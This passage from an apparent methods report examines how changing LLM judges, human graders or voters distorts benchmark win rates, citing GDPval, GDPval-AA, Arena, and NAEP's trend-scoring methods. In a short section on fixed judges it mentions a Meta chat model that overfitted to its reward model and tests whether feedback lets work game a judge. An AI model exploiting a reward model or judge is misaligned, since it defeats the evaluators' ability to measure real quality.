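Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5, by 0.31 standard deviations on the 48 proposals and 0.33 on the larger set. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3, by 0.30 standard deviations on the 48 proposals but only 0.11 on the larger set, where the confidence interval included zero, so Zhang and Yang treat Gemma's shift towards strictness as uncertain.

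Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals in the larger set the same score. It still wrote a different justification for each proposal, and its lists of defects distinguished sound proposals from flawed ones, so the failure occurred when it turned its assessment into a number. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning restored part of the variation. When the same model version scored computer code, its scores did not cluster on one value.

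Newer judges might give different scores because they know more about the subject. To test this, Zhang and Yang gave the old and new versions of Qwen and Gemma identical facts about each proposal. The gap between the versions' scores hardly changed. Irrelevant facts in the same format had about as much effect as the relevant ones, so the small changes probably came from the altered prompt. The experiment does not rule out that better information matters, because the supplied facts covered few of the defects that human reviewers identified.

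### Changes of origin, order and resolution

Zhang and Yang write a judge's score as

score = g(w · z + b)

z is the judge's assessments of a proposal on criteria such as soundness and novelty, w is the weight on each criterion, and b is a constant that makes the judge generally lenient or strict. The function g turns the total into a score. Upgrading the judge can change any of these parts.

| Kind of change | What changes | Effect on the scores | Likely effect on a win rate |
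|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | b | All proposals move up or down together | Little or none if the same judge scores both answers |
| Order | w | Some proposals overtake others | Some verdicts reverse |
| Resolution | g | Different proposals receive the same score | Many wins and losses become ties |

The Qwen upgrade mainly shifted scores by a constant, b. If the same judge scores both answers in a pair, this shift doesn't affect the win rate unless both answers reach the top of the scale and tie. A harsh human rater's severity cancels out in the same way.

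A difference in leniency between judges affects the win rate if the developer saves money by reusing the reference model's old scores. If two equally good models have independent, normally distributed scores and only the new model's answers go to the more lenient judge, a shift of 0.33 standard deviations would raise the new model's win rate from 50% to about 59%.

The Gemma upgrade changed how the judge ranked the proposals. The new version was stricter than the old one on the weakest third, by 0.80 standard deviations, and more lenient on the strongest third, by 0.43. These shifts partly offset each other, so the average changed little. A wider spread of scores could produce the same pattern, but the ranking also changed by more than chance would explain. Between versions, the membership of the top 30% changed by 35 percentage points more than it did when the same version scored the proposals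 twice. For Qwen, the difference was 12 points, so that upgrade also did more than shift every score by the same amount.

Changes in rank order most directly affect preference judgments. A judge that gives more weight to evidence and less to novelty will reverse some verdicts, whether it scores answers separately or compares them side by side. The win rate will change if those reversals favour one model more often than the other.

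After the Mistral upgrade, the judge mainly lost resolution, tying 86% of pairs of proposals. The effect of these ties on a win rate depends on how they are counted. Suppose a model won 70% of comparisons under an old judge that never declared ties, and the new judge ties 86% of them and splits the rest in the same proportion. The model's win rate stays at 70% if ties are excluded, but falls to 52.8% if each tie counts as half a win.

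| Rule for ties | Win rate with the new judge |
|---|---|
| A tie counts as a loss | 9.8% |
| A tie counts as half a win | 52.8% |
| Ties drop out | 70.0% |
| A tie counts as a win | 95.8% |

Dropping ties preserves the win rate in this example, but it leaves only 14% of the verdicts, which greatly increases sampling error. A judge that compares answers directly doesn't give scores that can collapse, but it can fail in a similar way by nearly always choosing the first answer.

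These are predictions from the three kinds of change. Zhang and Yang did not test pairs of answers to the same prompt, so their exact figures should not be applied to win rates. Two answers to one prompt usually resemble each other more than two research proposals do, so ties and reversals could be more common. But a judge that sees both answers together may notice differences that it would miss when scoring them separately.

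### Newer judges are not consistently stricter

Zhang and Yang also tested two upgrades of commercial models.

| Upgrade | Change in average score, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter, possibly no change |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient, but most scores identical |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | 0.73 stricter |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash to V4 Pro | 0.42 more lenient |

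The DeepSeek figure comes from the 48 proposals, and the others come from larger sets. Five upgrades are too few to estimate which direction is more common, but they show that newer judges are not always stricter.

Switching to a better judge can raise or lower scores, depending on the old judge's mistakes. Qwen 3.5 had scored sound proposals too low, so correcting this raised the average score. Gemma 3 had scored flawed proposals too high, so correcting this lowered their scores. Both new versions separated sound proposals from flawed ones more clearly than the old ones did. Gemma 4's scores also matched human reviewers' ratings of soundness better than the other five open-weight judges' scores did, but the upgrade to Gemma 4 caused the largest excess change in ranking. A judge that is better for future work may therefore be a poor choice for extending a trend measured with an older judge.

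Switching to a judge from another model family usually changed the top-ranked proposals more than upgrading within a family. Across twelve such switches, 40–77% of the top 30% of proposals differed, compared with 34–52% across the three upgrades within a family. Zhang and Yang made this comparison after the main experiment and call it exploratory. They also propose a check of about 200 calls that would identify the kind of change before a new judge is put into use.

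### The case for LLM judges

LLM judges have these problems, but they are fast. In Jha's experiment, a single workstation produced 5,000 verdicts in 49 to 122 minutes, depending on the judge, or roughly one per second. At this speed, a developer can evaluate every checkpoint or rejudge a whole year's saved answers.

Human labels can also cost more than their nominal price. For *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), crowd workers labelled whether "they" referred to one person or several. The nominal price was $40.98 per 100 examples, but the researchers had to discard the work of 23 of the 41 workers, which raised the cost to $93.33 per 100 usable examples. Preference judgments of long answers take more time and would probably cost more.

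A weak LLM judge can produce a useful ranking of other models. Remeli and Hardt report that OpenAI's small gpt-oss-20b model answered only 4.9% of SimpleQA's factual questions correctly. When it compared other models' answers, the resulting ranking disagreed with the accuracy ranking on only 20% of model pairs, versus 38.2% when it marked each answer separately as right or wrong. This result does not extend to tasks without correct answers.

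The strongest advantage of an open-weight judge for tracking a long-running trend is that a developer can save it and use exactly the same version later. Human raters leave, learn and change their minds, and the provider of a commercial judge may alter the service without changing the model's name.

The prompt, the output format, the order of the answers and the software that reads the verdicts must also stay fixed. Even then, a judge that uses random sampling will not give identical verdicts every time. When Zhang and Yang ran the same version of Qwen twice, 24% to 29% of the proposals in its top 30% changed. Repeated runs can measure this variation and reduce it by averaging, but they can't remove a bias that appears in every run.

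A fixed judge may also become less useful as developers learn what it rewards. Meta encountered this when a version of its social chat model overfitted to the reward model. Zhang and Yang looked for a similar effect by revising 40 proposals over six rounds with a judge's feedback, and also revising 20 of them without it for comparison. They detected no advantage from the feedback that was specific to that judge, and their results exclude an advantage of 0.26 standard deviations or more. Six rounds of light revision are a much weaker test than training a model against the same judge for months.

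## What published leaderboards and model reports show

Outside controlled experiments, readers learn about a change of judge only if a developer or leaderboard operator discloses it. Some publish a dated list of every change, and others give only the latest win rate.

### How experts grade GDPval

In OpenAI's GDPval, models produce real work products, such as spreadsheets, legal briefs and nursing care plans, and people from the relevant occupation compare each one with an expert's version. Patwardhan and colleagues collected three pieces of work from each model for each of 220 tasks, and three graders judged each piece, making 1,980 comparisons per model. At just over an hour per comparison, that is roughly 2,000 hours of professional time. Graders took an average of 109 minutes the first time they saw a task, at an estimated cost of $86. At that rate, grading one model would cost about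 $170,000, though repeat comparisons on the same task probably go faster.

OpenAI also trained an automated grader to imitate the experts. It agreed with them 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. Agreement rates don't show how far a win rate would move if the grader replaced the experts. Without ties, the 34% disagreement could shift the win rate by anything from zero to 34 points in either direction. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) describes the grader as less reliable than the experts and states that OpenAI does not use it to replace them.

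The human graders weren't supposed to know which work came from a model, but Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that the graders may have guessed. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Graders who learn to recognise these habits might become harsher or more lenient towards AI work, so the judging could change between rounds even if OpenAI kept the same graders and instructions.

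### OpenAI's series from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4

OpenAI's headline figure counts a tie with the human expert as a success.

| Model | Wins or ties | Who judged, according to the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.8% | Experts from the relevant occupations |
| GPT-5.2 | 70.9% | "Expert human judges" |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% | Not stated with the result |

The GPT-5.2 figure comes from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025), which also repeats the figure for GPT-5. OpenAI published the GPT-5.4 figure in March 2026. OpenAI does not say in either announcement whether the graders, vendors or instructions stayed the same between rounds, though it may have kept them all constant.

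OpenAI sometimes warns readers about changed conditions. Its GPT-5.4 announcement explains that it tested GPT-5.4 later than GPT-5.2 on BrowseComp, a test of web research, so the scores also reflect changes in its search system and the internet. OpenAI also blocked more websites for the newer model. The announcement has no similar note for GDPval, which might mean that nothing changed in that test but doesn't guarantee it.

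OpenAI apparently did not have GPT-5.2's work graded again alongside GPT-5.4's. The March announcement gives the same GDPval scores for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2 Pro as the December one, 70.9% and 74.1%, and a new round of grading would probably not reproduce both to the decimal. By contrast, GPT-5.2's score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics test, rose from 14.6% to 18.8% between the two announcements. GPT-5.4's 12.1-point gain over GPT-5.2 on GDPval therefore seems to come from comparing separate rounds of grading, which assumes that the judging stayed the same.

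The models also worked under different conditions. OpenAI notes that GPT-5.2 had tools in ChatGPT that GPT-5 lacked, and OpenAI ran GPT-5.4 at a slightly higher reasoning setting than GPT-5.2. In the original GDPval study, a prompt telling GPT-5 to check its files carefully raised its win rate by five points. The prompt improved the work rather than changing how it was judged, which shows that a model's work can improve, and its win rate rise, without any change to the model.

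### Why ties matter so much in GDPval

In December 2025, OpenAI published the results for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 under three rules, which give very different gains.

| Rule | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins or ties | 38.8% | 70.9% | 32.1 points |
| "No ties" | 37.1% | 61.0% | 23.9 points |
| Clear wins only | 35.5% | 49.8% | 14.3 points |

GPT-5 tied with the experts in 3.3% of comparisons and GPT-5.2 in 21.1%, calculated by subtracting the rate of clear wins from the rate of wins or ties. Extra ties therefore account for more than half of the gain in wins or ties, 17.8 of the 32.1 points.

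OpenAI does not define "no ties". Dropping the ties would give GPT-5.2 a win rate of 63.1%, and counting each tie as half a win would give 60.4%. The published 61.0% could come from asking graders to pick a winner even when they saw no real difference. In that case, they would have chosen GPT-5.2 in about 53% of the comparisons they would otherwise have tied.

The increase in ties is probably too large to be explained only by the model getting closer to the experts' level, though that should make ties more common. One extension of the Bradley–Terry model assumes that graders declare a tie whenever the difference they perceive is smaller than a fixed threshold. With the threshold that fits GPT-5's results, a model as good as the experts would tie with them only about 3.5% of the time.

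The published figures are not enough to determine which of several possible explanations accounts for the increase. According to Patwardhan and colleagues, GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors, which are easy to notice. If GPT-5.2 avoided these errors, much of its work might have become hard to distinguish from an expert's. The graders might also have become more willing to declare ties, or received a different form or different instructions. GPT-5.2 Pro tied in only 14.1% of comparisons, so if the same graders judged both versions, the work itself considerably affected the number of ties.

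### Evidence that GPT-5.4 really improved

OpenAI reports in its GPT-5.4 announcement that human raters preferred GPT-5.4's presentations to GPT-5.2's 68.0% of the time. Because the same raters saw both models' work, this comparison does not depend on two rounds of judging being alike.

The Bradley–Terry model allows a rough comparison between this result and the GDPval series. If the threshold for a tie stayed fixed, the rise from 70.9% to 83.0% implies that GPT-5.4 would beat GPT-5.2 about 67% of the time. That is close to the 68.0% in the direct comparison, though the match may be partly luck. The direct comparison covers only presentations, and OpenAI does not give the number of raters or the rule for ties. It supports a real improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, but it is not evidence about the earlier and larger jump from GPT-5.

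Chance is also unlikely to explain the whole 12.1-point gain. If OpenAI used the same 220 tasks in both rounds, the margin of error for the gain would be only about 8 points, even if all the verdicts on one task contained no more information than a single verdict. But this margin doesn't account for a change of graders.

### GDPval-AA and its revisions

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models, runs its own version of GDPval called GDPval-AA. It uses the 220 public GDPval tasks, but language models judge the work, and they usually compare two models with each other rather than a model with a human expert. Artificial Analysis converts the results into Elo ratings. It also publishes a version history for its Intelligence Index, which combines several tests and included GDPval-AA until October 2026.

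| Date in 2026 | Name of the test | Change |
|---|---|---|
| January to June | GDPval-AA | Gemini 3.1 Pro replaces Gemini 3 Pro as the only judge |
| June | GDPval-AA v2 | Three judges, a new scale, more turns and new software |
| September | GDPval-AA v2 | Newer models replace the three judges |
| September to October | GDPval-AA v2.1 | A new fixed point for the scale and a new rating formula |

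Artificial Analysis had to make the first change when it did, replacing Gemini 3 Pro, because Google was withdrawing the model from service. Anyone who relies on a commercial judge can face the same problem in the middle of a series.

Artificial Analysis rated one model before and after the June revision. On June 9, its *Claude Fable 5* (2026) reported a rating of 1932 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. A week later, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rating of 1818 for the same model on v2. The two ratings are on different scales, so the 114-point drop doesn't show that the model became worse or that the new judges liked its work less. On a single scale, a gap of that size would mean that the stronger side wins about 66% of the time.

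Artificial Analysis made several changes at once. It replaced the single judge with a rotating panel, so that one of three judges decides each comparison, and reset the scale so that human experts have a rating of 1000. It also raised the limit on each task from 100 turns to 250, where a turn is one message from the model and any actions that go with it. It added software to the model's workspace and let the model give up on a task early. The longer limit and the new software could change the files a model submits, while the new panel could change the verdicts on those files.

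Many combinations of these effects would produce a fall of 114 points. The following two are invented.

| Source of the change | Possibility A | Possibility B |
|---|---|---|
| New scale | −150 | −80 |
| Longer limit and new software | +60 | +20 |
| New judges | −24 | −54 |
| Total | −114 | −114 |

Because of the identification problem, collecting more comparisons with the new system would not show how much of the 114 points came from each cause. To separate the causes, the old judge and the new panel would have to judge the same files and have their ratings put on one scale.

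The whole Intelligence Index also changed that week. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5 scored 64.9 on June 9, about five points ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On the revised Index, Claude Fable 5 scored 60 on June 16, and GPT-5.5 scored 55. Both scores fell by about five points, so the drop reflects the revised tests more than either model. Comparing Claude Fable 5's June 16 score with another model's score from early June would misstate the difference by about five points.

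### Ratings against the human baseline

The new scale also allows a loose comparison between GDPval-AA and OpenAI's human grading. GPT-5.5 was rated 1531 on v2, 531 points above the human experts. On the usual Elo scale, that gap implies that GPT-5.5 would win about 95.5% of comparisons with them, counting ties as half a win. OpenAI's graders gave GPT-5.4 a win rate of 83.0% against human experts, even with ties counted as full wins.

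The LLM judges may favour AI work more than human experts do, but this comparison can't establish that because GPT-5.5 is newer than GPT-5.4 and the two tests gave the models different tools. The 95.5% also comes mostly from comparisons between models, so it relies on the Bradley–Terry assumption that a single score for each competitor can predict the win rate in any pairing. The 95.5% and the 83.0% should therefore not appear on the same trend line, even though both tests use GDPval tasks.

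### A new judge panel under the same name

In September 2026, Artificial Analysis changed its panel of judges for GDPval-AA v2 to Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, but kept the test's name. Soon afterwards, it renamed the test v2.1 when it revised only how it calculates and scales the ratings. It fixed DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's rating at 1600 and adopted a formula that accounts for differences in the quality of judges. According to Artificial Analysis, the order of the models stayed largely the same.

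The test was renamed when its scale changed but not when its judges changed, so a reader who checked only the name would miss the new panel. The panel does appear in the version history of the Intelligence Index, which went from version 4.3 to 4.3.1.

Artificial Analysis has published ratings for two models from before and after these changes. It reported the earlier ratings on September 1 (Artificial Analysis, 2026), and the later ones come from its *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*.

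| Model | v2, September 1 | v2.1, November | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1853 | 1767 | −86 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1824 | 1730 | −94 |
| Gap | 29 | 37 | +8 |

The ratings of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 both fell by about 90 points between September and November, while the gap between them grew by only 8. Resetting the scale would produce this pattern. Each rating on v2.1 has a margin of error of 18 points, so the change in the gap could easily be due to chance. Claude Fable 5.1's expected win rate against Claude Opus 5 was 54.2% in September and 55.3% in November.

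This is more informative than the June comparison, because a new fixed point for the scale moves both models equally and leaves the gap between them unchanged. But it is a weak test of the new judges because both models come from Anthropic. A judge that favoured or penalised Anthropic's style would probably move both ratings together, which would change their gaps to models from OpenAI or Google but not the gap between them. New competitors also joined the leaderboard between September and November, and their results can shift the ratings of older models.

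Artificial Analysis sends every task with audio or video to Gemini 3.8 Flash, because it can process those files directly. These tasks in effect have one judge, so replacing that model could affect their results more than changing part of the panel affects results on the other tasks.

### What Artificial Analysis discloses

Artificial Analysis publishes much more about its judging than OpenAI does about GDPval's graders. In its methodology, it names the current judges, gives their reasoning settings and explains how it chooses pairs of models to compare. It counts ties as half a win and shuffles the two submissions so that neither model always comes first. For several other tests, it warns that scores from different versions are not comparable.

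On AA-Briefcase, a related test of office work, Artificial Analysis freezes a model's rating for the Intelligence Index when it adds the model, which keeps the published score from drifting as new competitors arrive. But AA-Briefcase received new judges in September too. Unless Artificial Analysis recalculated the older ratings, models added before and after that date could have ratings from different panels, so their scores may not be comparable.

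AA-Briefcase also limits such problems in its pass-or-fail section, where the same judge always grades a given check. If one judge is stricter than another, all models face that strictness on the same checks. This protects comparisons only while the judges stay the same. The September revision kept the judges for these checks and replaced only those that compare two submissions.

### Arena's changing voters

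Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, has no fixed rater pool because visitors choose when to take part. A popular new feature or a news story could bring in people with different tastes. Arena doesn't collect votes in separate rounds, so there would be no break between rounds to mark the change.

Arena's design gives some protection against changes in who votes, because a new model competes with older ones before the same visitors and any change affects both models. But the ratings combine votes from long periods. The rating of a model that Arena no longer offers is based on votes from earlier visitors, while a new model's rating is based on recent votes, so comparing the two partly compares two groups of voters.

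A leaderboard's order can change even when the ratings barely move. In Zhao, Rush and Goyal's simulation, making 10% of votes random moved some models by up to five places. But if a model wins 55% of its contests with a rival, the same share of random votes shrinks its lead only from about 35 Elo points to 31.

Huang, Shen and colleagues found that removing nine influential votes changed the leader. This is a worst case. It shows that first place can depend on very few votes, but it does not show that the whole ranking is unreliable. Neither study observed a change in who uses Arena.

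### Arena's adjustment for style

Arena also changed how it turns votes into a ranking. It introduced an optional adjustment for length and formatting in 2024 and made the adjusted ranking the default in 2025. A model that writes long, heavily formatted answers could therefore drop on the default leaderboard even if the votes stayed the same.

LMArena's published weight for length, 0.238, corresponds to about 41 Elo points for each unit of difference on the regression's scale. If a model's answers were on average half a unit longer than its opponents', adjusting for length would remove about 20 points from its lead, which is enough to change the order of closely matched models.

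The adjustment can also make the ranking less sensitive to changes in voters' taste for long answers. If new visitors like long answers more than earlier ones did, the regression can give length a higher weight instead of giving wordy models a higher rating. However, a single weight for all votes would average old and new tastes, so it would correct too little for the new voters and too much for the old ones. The adjustment also doesn't help if new visitors are worse at noticing factual errors, because the regression has no measure of accuracy.

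A developer comparing an old Arena ranking with a new one should check whether both include the adjustment. Unlike a change of voters, the adjustment is easy to identify, and anyone with the original votes can calculate the ranking with and without it.

### AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard

Automatic leaderboards made similar changes earlier. The first version of AlpacaEval compared models with OpenAI's text-davinci-003 and used GPT-4 as the judge. The second version, in January 2024, used the much stronger GPT-4 Turbo as both the reference model and the judge. A 50% win rate then meant matching a better model, so a lower win rate on the new version could still represent progress. The developers later added a correction for response length, which changed the published win rates again.

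Arena-Hard first used GPT-4 Turbo to compare models with an early version of GPT-4. Its second version, in 2025, introduced new prompts, new judges and stronger reference models at the same time. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard both gave their revisions new version numbers, so a careful reader could tell scores from different versions apart. Readers can't do this when a paper reports only "the AlpacaEval win rate" or "the Arena-Hard score".

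### Counting breaks is not measuring them

Published histories are a poor basis for ranking evaluators by stability, because the number of known changes depends on what evaluators disclose as well as on how often their judging changes. Artificial Analysis appears to change its judging often because it lists its changes, while an evaluator that publishes no history appears stable even if its judging changes.

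The announcements and version histories for GDPval and GDPval-AA identify some changes to the judging precisely, but they don't include the old and new judges' verdicts on the same work. So a reader can see that scores from before and after a change aren't directly comparable, but can't calculate how many points the new judges added or removed.

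## Detecting a change of judging with fixed comparisons and calibration sets

A developer can measure how many points a new set of judges adds to or removes from a win rate by having the old and new judges assess the same answers. Educational testing agencies developed methods for this long before anyone rated language models, partly in response to an unexplained fall in children's reading scores.

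### The 1986 reading anomaly

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tests samples of American students to track achievement over many years. Its 1986 reading results showed a large drop since 1984 among 9- and 17-year-olds, but a slight improvement among 13-year-olds. Education Week (1988) reported that NAEP officials doubted the drop because the pattern was odd and because test publishers and state officials had seen nothing similar in their own results. NAEP postponed publication and looked for a cause.

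Beaton, Ferris and colleagues (1988), in *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*, ruled out errors in sampling, scaling and quality control. They could not rule out changes in how NAEP had run the test, and concluded that they could not estimate the size of those changes' effect from the existing data. A developer who changes the model and the raters together faces the same identification problem. Rothman (1988), in *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design*, reported that most members of an expert panel blamed the changes in the test. One member, the Harvard education professor Jeanne Chall, argued that the decline in reading scores was real.

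NAEP tested students again in 1988, using both the 1984 and the 1986 versions of the test. *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (Zwick, Beaton and colleagues, 1990) concluded that the drop probably came mostly from asking the 1984 questions in a different context, and advised, "When measuring change, do not change the measure." Chall was partly right, since reading had declined slightly by 1986 before recovering in 1988. The report described the results as "not fully understood", and NAEP continued to leave 1986 out of its trends (Rothman, *'Anomaly' in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed*, 1990).

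NAEP reused old questions, but students did worse on them when they appeared in a new context. A developer who reuses old answers therefore has to keep their context the same too.

### Trend scoring

Written answers add another difficulty because their raters can change between tests. Testing agencies check for this with trend scoring, in which current raters rescore a sample of answers from an earlier year. *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* (Donoghue, McClellan and Hess, 2022) describes the purpose of trend scoring as finding out whether current raters have drifted from the original scoring. The same method works when software replaces human raters or a new version of the software replaces an old one.

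NCES, the federal statistics agency responsible for NAEP, sets limits for this check. On questions with two or three possible scores, the agreement between old and new scores should be within 8% of the agreement between raters in the previous assessment. This allows for the disagreement that exists between raters even when nothing has changed. A limit of that size would be too loose for win rates, however, because all 8 points of extra disagreement could favour one model.

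The choice of old answers can also create a false shift. Suppose a model won half of its comparisons in the first round, and the same raters would reverse 20% of their verdicts if they judged the pairs again. These reversals cancel out over the whole round, but may not in a sample that the developer chose by looking at the verdicts.

| Saved sample | Wins at first | Wins when the same raters judge again | Apparent shift |
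|---|---|---|---|
| 80 wins and 20 losses | 80 | 64 + 4 = 68 | −12 points |
| 50 wins and 50 losses | 50 | 40 + 10 = 50 | 0 |
| 20 wins and 80 losses | 20 | 16 + 16 = 32 | +12 points |

A developer who saves mostly wins will therefore see a decline even if the raters have not changed. *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) shows that the standard analysis, which ignores how the agency selected the answers, could report leniency, strictness or no drift depending on the selection alone. Donoghue and Sgammato recommend examining each original score separately. For preference ratings, this would mean comparing how often the new raters reverse saved wins with how often a second rater in the first round disagreed with a win, and doing the same for losses. The simpler solution is to choose the pairs at random, regardless of who won.

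### Anchor comparisons in practice

An anchor comparison is a saved pair of answers that raters judge again in later rounds, which applies trend scoring to preferences. The developer draws a random sample of pairs from an ordinary round and, for each one, stores the prompt, both answers exactly as the raters saw them, any attached files and every individual verdict. Storing only the prompts and model names isn't enough, because a model may give a different answer next time or no longer be available.

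In each later round, the rating software mixes the saved pairs, unmarked, with the new ones. It shuffles which answer comes first and spreads the saved pairs through the round so that they don't all reach raters at the start of a shift. Putting the saved pairs in a separate batch would risk repeating NAEP's mistake, because raters might treat the batch as a test and work more carefully than usual. A separate batch doesn't affect an LLM judge that assesses each pair independently, but the judge must use the same prompt, settings and software for the saved pairs as for the new ones.

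The developer then counts the reversals in each direction. Suppose raters judge 1,000 saved pairs again, and 180 verdicts change from a loss to a win for the model while 120 change from a win to a loss. The model's win rate on these pairs has risen by 6 points, with a margin of error of about 3.4 points, although its answers are the same. If the published win rate also rose by 6 points in that round, the change in judging could account for the whole gain.

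Anchor comparisons provide the new judges' verdicts on the old model's answers, which the two published totals lack. But the comparisons measure the combined effect of everything that changed in the judging. If a developer hires new raters and shortens the time limit in the same month, they will not show which change caused the shift.

### What a calibration set adds

A shift on anchor comparisons doesn't show whether the judging got better or worse. To find that out, the developer needs a calibration set, a fixed set of items with labels agreed in advance. Suppose a panel has labelled 100 pairs and decided the model should win 50. The old judges gave it 60 wins and the new judges give it 54. The table shows two ways this could happen.

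| Judges | Wins on the 50 pairs labelled as wins | Wins on the 50 pairs labelled as losses | Win rate | Agreement with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old judges | 42 | 18 | 60% | 74% |
| New judges, case 1 | 45 | 9 | 54% | 86% |
| New judges, case 2 | 36 | 18 | 54% | 68% |

The win rate falls by 6 points in both cases. In case 1 the new judges recognise more of the model's losses and agree with the panel more often. In case 2 they miss more of the model's wins and agree with the panel less often, even though their win rate is closer to the panel's 50%. The developer should therefore compare individual verdicts with the labels, as well as comparing the totals.

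Good labels are hard to obtain for preferences, because two careful people can want different answers. Liu and colleagues calculated how many of one rater's verdicts an expert would have to check to tell whether the rater was working carefully. On three of four preference datasets, the expert would have to check between 100 and 500 verdicts, under assumptions that favoured the expert. They point out that a company that can afford so many expert checks could hire the experts as raters instead, but would then need a way to check the experts.

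Their coin model of careless raters shows why so many checks are necessary. If η is the share of comparisons that a rater judges carefully, the chance of matching the expert is

(1 + cη) / 2

Here c measures how strongly the rater and the expert share preferences, with 1 meaning that they always favour the same answer. If c is 0.3 and the share of comparisons the rater judges carefully falls from 95% to 80%, agreement drops from about 64% to 62%, which is easy to miss.

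Liu and colleagues suggest having each rater judge some pairs twice. A careful rater should usually give the same verdict both times, whatever the expert prefers. If careful raters change their minds on 5% of repeated pairs, the same fall in careful work reduces self-agreement from about 93% to 86%. This is a better test of carelessness, but it can't detect a change in taste. A rater who always picks the longer answer would give the same verdict every time, and so might one who copies every pair into a chatbot. A developer still needs anchor comparisons to detect a new pool of careful raters who prefer longer answers.

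### How many pairs the check needs

Judging the same pairs twice is more efficient than judging fresh ones, because the difficulty of the prompts and the quality of the answers stay fixed. Only the pairs whose verdicts change add noise. Let d be the shift that the developer wants to detect, and r the share of pairs that would receive a different verdict. Without ties, the number of pairs required is about

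n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (r − d²) / d²

The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real shift of size d, which statisticians call 80% power. With fresh pairs in both rounds, the number for each round is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the win rate. For a 5-point shift with 30% of verdicts changing, the first formula gives about 930 pairs. The second gives about 1,570 pairs per round for a win rate near 50%.

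| Shift to detect | Re-judged pairs, 10% change | Re-judged pairs, 30% change | Re-judged pairs, 45% change | Fresh pairs in each round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 310 | 930 | 1,400 | 1,570 |
| 3 points | 860 | 2,610 | 3,920 | 4,360 |
| 2 points | 1,950 | 5,880 | 8,820 | 9,810 |

A figure of 30% is realistic for single verdicts or small groups, since Jha's experts and crowd workers picked opposite winners about that often in the main MultiPref ranking. Reliably detecting the largest shift that Jha measured, 2.8 points, would take about 3,000 saved pairs. A set of 200 pairs would reliably detect only shifts of about 11 points or more.

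Collecting several verdicts on each pair would reduce the number of pairs needed, because a majority verdict changes less often than a single one. Similarity between one rater's verdicts increases the number needed, as it does for an ordinary win rate.

A result that is not statistically significant doesn't show that the judging stayed the same. If raters judge 930 saved pairs again and the win rate doesn't move, the margin of error is still about 3.5 points either way. The developer should report that margin with the trend, because a two-point gain in the same round could come entirely from the judging.

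### Attributing an alarm to the product or the judge

Some developers monitor a product by having an LLM judge score its answers continuously, and an alarm sounds when the average score falls. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes a way to tell whether a change in the product or in the judge caused the alarm. The paper is a single-author preprint and covers scores for individual answers rather than win rates.

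The method uses a calibration set of 200 items with human scores. For every five answers from the product, the current judge also re-scores one randomly chosen item from the set. The software tracks the gap between the judge's and human scores and compares it with the initial gap. The set contains none of the product's new answers, so a worse product can't affect this gap, and a lasting change must come from the judge.

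The product's scores and the calibration set now each have an alarm. Li's rule attributes the problem to the judge if the calibration alarm sounds first, or if it sounds within a fixed waiting period after the product alarm. It attributes the problem to the product only if the waiting period passes without a calibration alarm. The wait is necessary because a stricter judge also lowers the product's scores and may set off the product alarm first.

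Li tested the rule on simulated streams of 1,200 answers, with the change occurring after the first 300. Li used two datasets, one of assistant answers (HelpSteer2) and one of summaries. In one experiment, Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge. In another, the judge stayed the same but received a stricter prompt, with instructions to reserve the top score for flawless work and choose the lower score when in doubt.

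| Result | HelpSteer2 | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| New judge version detected | 60 of 60 runs | 50 of 60 runs |
| Stricter prompt attributed to the judge | 110 of 120 runs | 120 of 120 runs |
| False alarms with no change, repeated z-tests | 75% of runs | 67% of runs |
| False alarms with no change, Li's method | 3% of runs | 3% of runs |

The first result barely tests whether the rule can tell the two causes apart. The new judge version was more lenient, and the product alarm responds only to falling scores, so the rule could not have mistaken the change for a worse product. The stricter prompt is the better test. The rule made the 110 correct attributions with a waiting period of 300 answers. With a wait of 50, it made 91.

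Half of the 120 runs with the stricter prompt also included a real decline in the product. Li counts "judge" as the correct verdict in these runs, because a team can't trust the product's scores until it has dealt with the change of judge. But a team that took this verdict to mean that the product hadn't declined would have missed a real decline in 53 of the 110 runs.

The calibration set also has to supply evidence quickly enough. With 50 items, and one re-scored for every 20 answers, the method detected the new judge version in 4 of 60 runs on each dataset. In another test with the smaller set, the rule wrongly attributed an artificial drop in the judge's scores to a change in the product in 48 of 60 runs on HelpSteer2. An undersized set can therefore be worse than none, because it gives the team an apparent reason to rule out the judge.

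### Why repeated tests need their own error control

The z-test is a standard way to check whether an average has moved further than chance would explain. At the usual 5% level, it gives a false alarm 5% of the time when a team runs it once, at a moment chosen in advance. If the team instead runs it after every new item and stops at the first significant result, it may run the test hundreds of times, and random fluctuations will eventually take the average past the limit. In Li's experiment, 16 of the 60 alarms that the repeated z-test raised on HelpSteer2 came before the judge changed.

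The same problem arises more slowly in ordinary rating rounds. If each of 14 rounds includes an independent test at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 51%. With weekly tests for a year, it is 93%.

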